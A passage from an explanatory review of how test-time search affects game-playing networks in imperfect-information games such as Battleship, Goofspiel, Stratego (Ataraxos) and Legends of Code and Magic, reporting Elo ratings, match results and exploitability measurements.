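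Among the weaker networks, the gadget reduced exploitability more than unsafe search did, partly because the fixed reference that protects unsafe search from large errors also limits how much it can improve. In Brown and Sandholm's hold'em experiments, by contrast, unsafe solving had usually done better than resolving.

In larger versions of Battleship and Goofspiel, the researchers could measure only match results. Each program played against a network from a different training run, and that network used the same extra time at each decision to continue its general training. Search during play won more than 80% of games in Battleship, so at least in that game the time was better used on the current situation. Unsafe search often did better than the gadget in these matches, although it was more exploitable than the gadget with weak networks in small games. The gadget may have learned more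 slowly because it scales down its updates.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which allows more than 10³³ arrangements. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe Ataraxos, a program that combines a policy network trained by self-play with a simpler form of search. For each move, Ataraxos uses a belief network to sample possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. It tries every legal move against the samples, lets the policy network play both sides for up to 40 moves in total, and averages the predicted results. It then makes a single adjustment to the network's move probabilities:

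new probability of move a ∝ [e^q(a) · ρ(a)^α · π(a)^β]^(1/(α + β)),

where q(a) is the average result, π(a) is the network's probability, and ρ(a) is the probability under a simple random reference strategy. The constants α = 0.002 and β = 0.02 control how strongly the result stays tied to the reference and to the network.

Suppose two moves are equally likely under both the reference and the network, but the simulations rate one higher by 0.02 (one percentage point in the chance of winning). Ataraxos then plays the higher-rated move 71% of the time. Without the tie to the network (β = 0), it would play that move almost always, so tiny errors in the simulations could decide the game.

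Sokota and colleagues measured the effect in Elo, a rating scale on which a 123-point lead means an expected score of about 67%.

| Search | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy network alone) | 2,095 | 2,091–2,100 |
| 200 simulations, 10 moves deep | 2,169 | 2,153–2,186 |
| 1,000 simulations, 40 moves deep | 2,218 | 2,177–2,266 |
| – assuming the opponent has played at random | 2,148 | 2,108–2,188 |
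| – without the tie to the network | 1,733 | 1,701–1,761 |

Adding search with the tie improved the network's rating, while adding search without it made the program far weaker than the same network alone. Sokota and colleagues explain that the network plays both sides in the simulations, so the untied search exploits the network's own peculiarities, which other opponents don't share.

Using search, Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

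In Barrage, a version with eight pieces per side, Niemeijer played 50 games against the network alone and 50 against the network with search. The network won 26, lost 21 and drew 3 without search, and won 31, lost 14 and drew 5 with it. Counting each draw as half a win, the network scored 55% alone and 67% with search, but over so few games the difference could be due to chance. The comparison may also understate the benefit of search, because Niemeijer had already studied the network's habits when he faced the version with search.

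None of these results measures exploitability, and Sokota and colleagues report no exploitability figures. The Elo ratings come from games against a fixed opponent, and Niemeijer had to find weaknesses by playing. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm tested the single-adjustment method. It made weak networks less exploitable in the small games. In the large-game matches, it did worse than all the methods that continued training, and it gained little in Battleship.

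### Legends of Code and Magic

A lower bound on exploitability is available for Legends of Code and Magic, a game designed for AI competitions in which players build 30-card decks and then battle with them. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) studied only the battle, which starts with about 2¹⁰¹ possible hidden states, too many to list. The game's reigning champion, ByteRL, is a policy network that plays without search.

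Rubin trained networks to imitate existing programs and added search. On each turn, the program generates several complete plans and samples possible opposing hands and decks. It simulates the opponent's next turn in each sample, and a value network rates the outcome. The program carries out the plan with the highest average rating. This search is unsound, meaning it is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, however long it runs.

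Search nevertheless made the program much stronger. Under competition time limits, one of Rubin's networks playing without search won 26.8% of its games against ByteRL. With search, it won 51.35% of 10,000 games.

Rubin tested exploitability by holding each program's strategy fixed and using reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The amount by which the attacker's win rate exceeds 50% is a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error.

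| Program under attack | Attacker's win rate at the end of training | Attacker's peak | Program's win rate against ByteRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% | 97.0% | about 50% |
| Search with 16 samples | 61.9% | 65.0% | 50.5% |
| Search with 64 samples | 69.3% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Both searching programs resisted the attack much better than ByteRL. But the top row shows ByteRL rather than Rubin's own network without search, so the gap of 21 to 28 points combines the effects of search and of a different network. The searching programs also knew the opponent's deck list during the attacks. It may also be harder to train an attacker against a program that searches, so the attacker's lower win rate may partly reflect a weaker attack.

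The table does not show that a wider search wins more matches, because both searching programs used 64 samples in the matches reported in the last column. One treated all cards as equally likely to be in the opponent's deck, while the other assumed the typical choices of the competition's runner-up. The attacks compared 16 samples with 64 and found the wider search easier to exploit by 7 points, but Rubin ran only one attack on each program, so the difference may come from variation between training runs. Rubin did not attack the version that won 51.35% under competition rules, which used up to 384 samples.

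Unsound search can do far worse in other games. When Schmid and colleagues tested a similar method in Leduc, it was about six times as exploitable as their best policy network. Rubin's measurements suggest why unsound search does less harm in Legends of Code and Magic. Different guesses about the opponent's cards usually led to the same winner, and the number of possibilities shrank quickly as players used their cards. In Leduc, the opponent's single hidden card often decides the hand.

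### When search helps, does nothing or harms

The exact measurements suggest that search helps most when the network still makes large mistakes and the program can model the current situation accurately. SePoT's results late in training show that even a well-trained network can benefit. Test-time training, however, made the strongest networks in two of the same kinds of game slightly worse. The most likely reason for the difference is that SePoT solved an exact game tree with CFR+, while test-time training relied on random samples and a learned belief model. But the studies used different networks, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

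Search helps very little when the program can rarely use it, as with SePoT in large versions of Goofspiel. It does harm when its errors are larger than the network's, or when it relies too heavily on a prediction of the opponent's play. A gadget game, a fixed reference or a tie to the network limits the harm from relying on that prediction, but none of them removes the noise in the search.

Leduc is the only poker game in which these studies measured exploitability. Full hold'em is far too large for a network to cover in training, so search probably has more errors to correct there. None of these studies tested this by comparing the same hold'em network with and without search.
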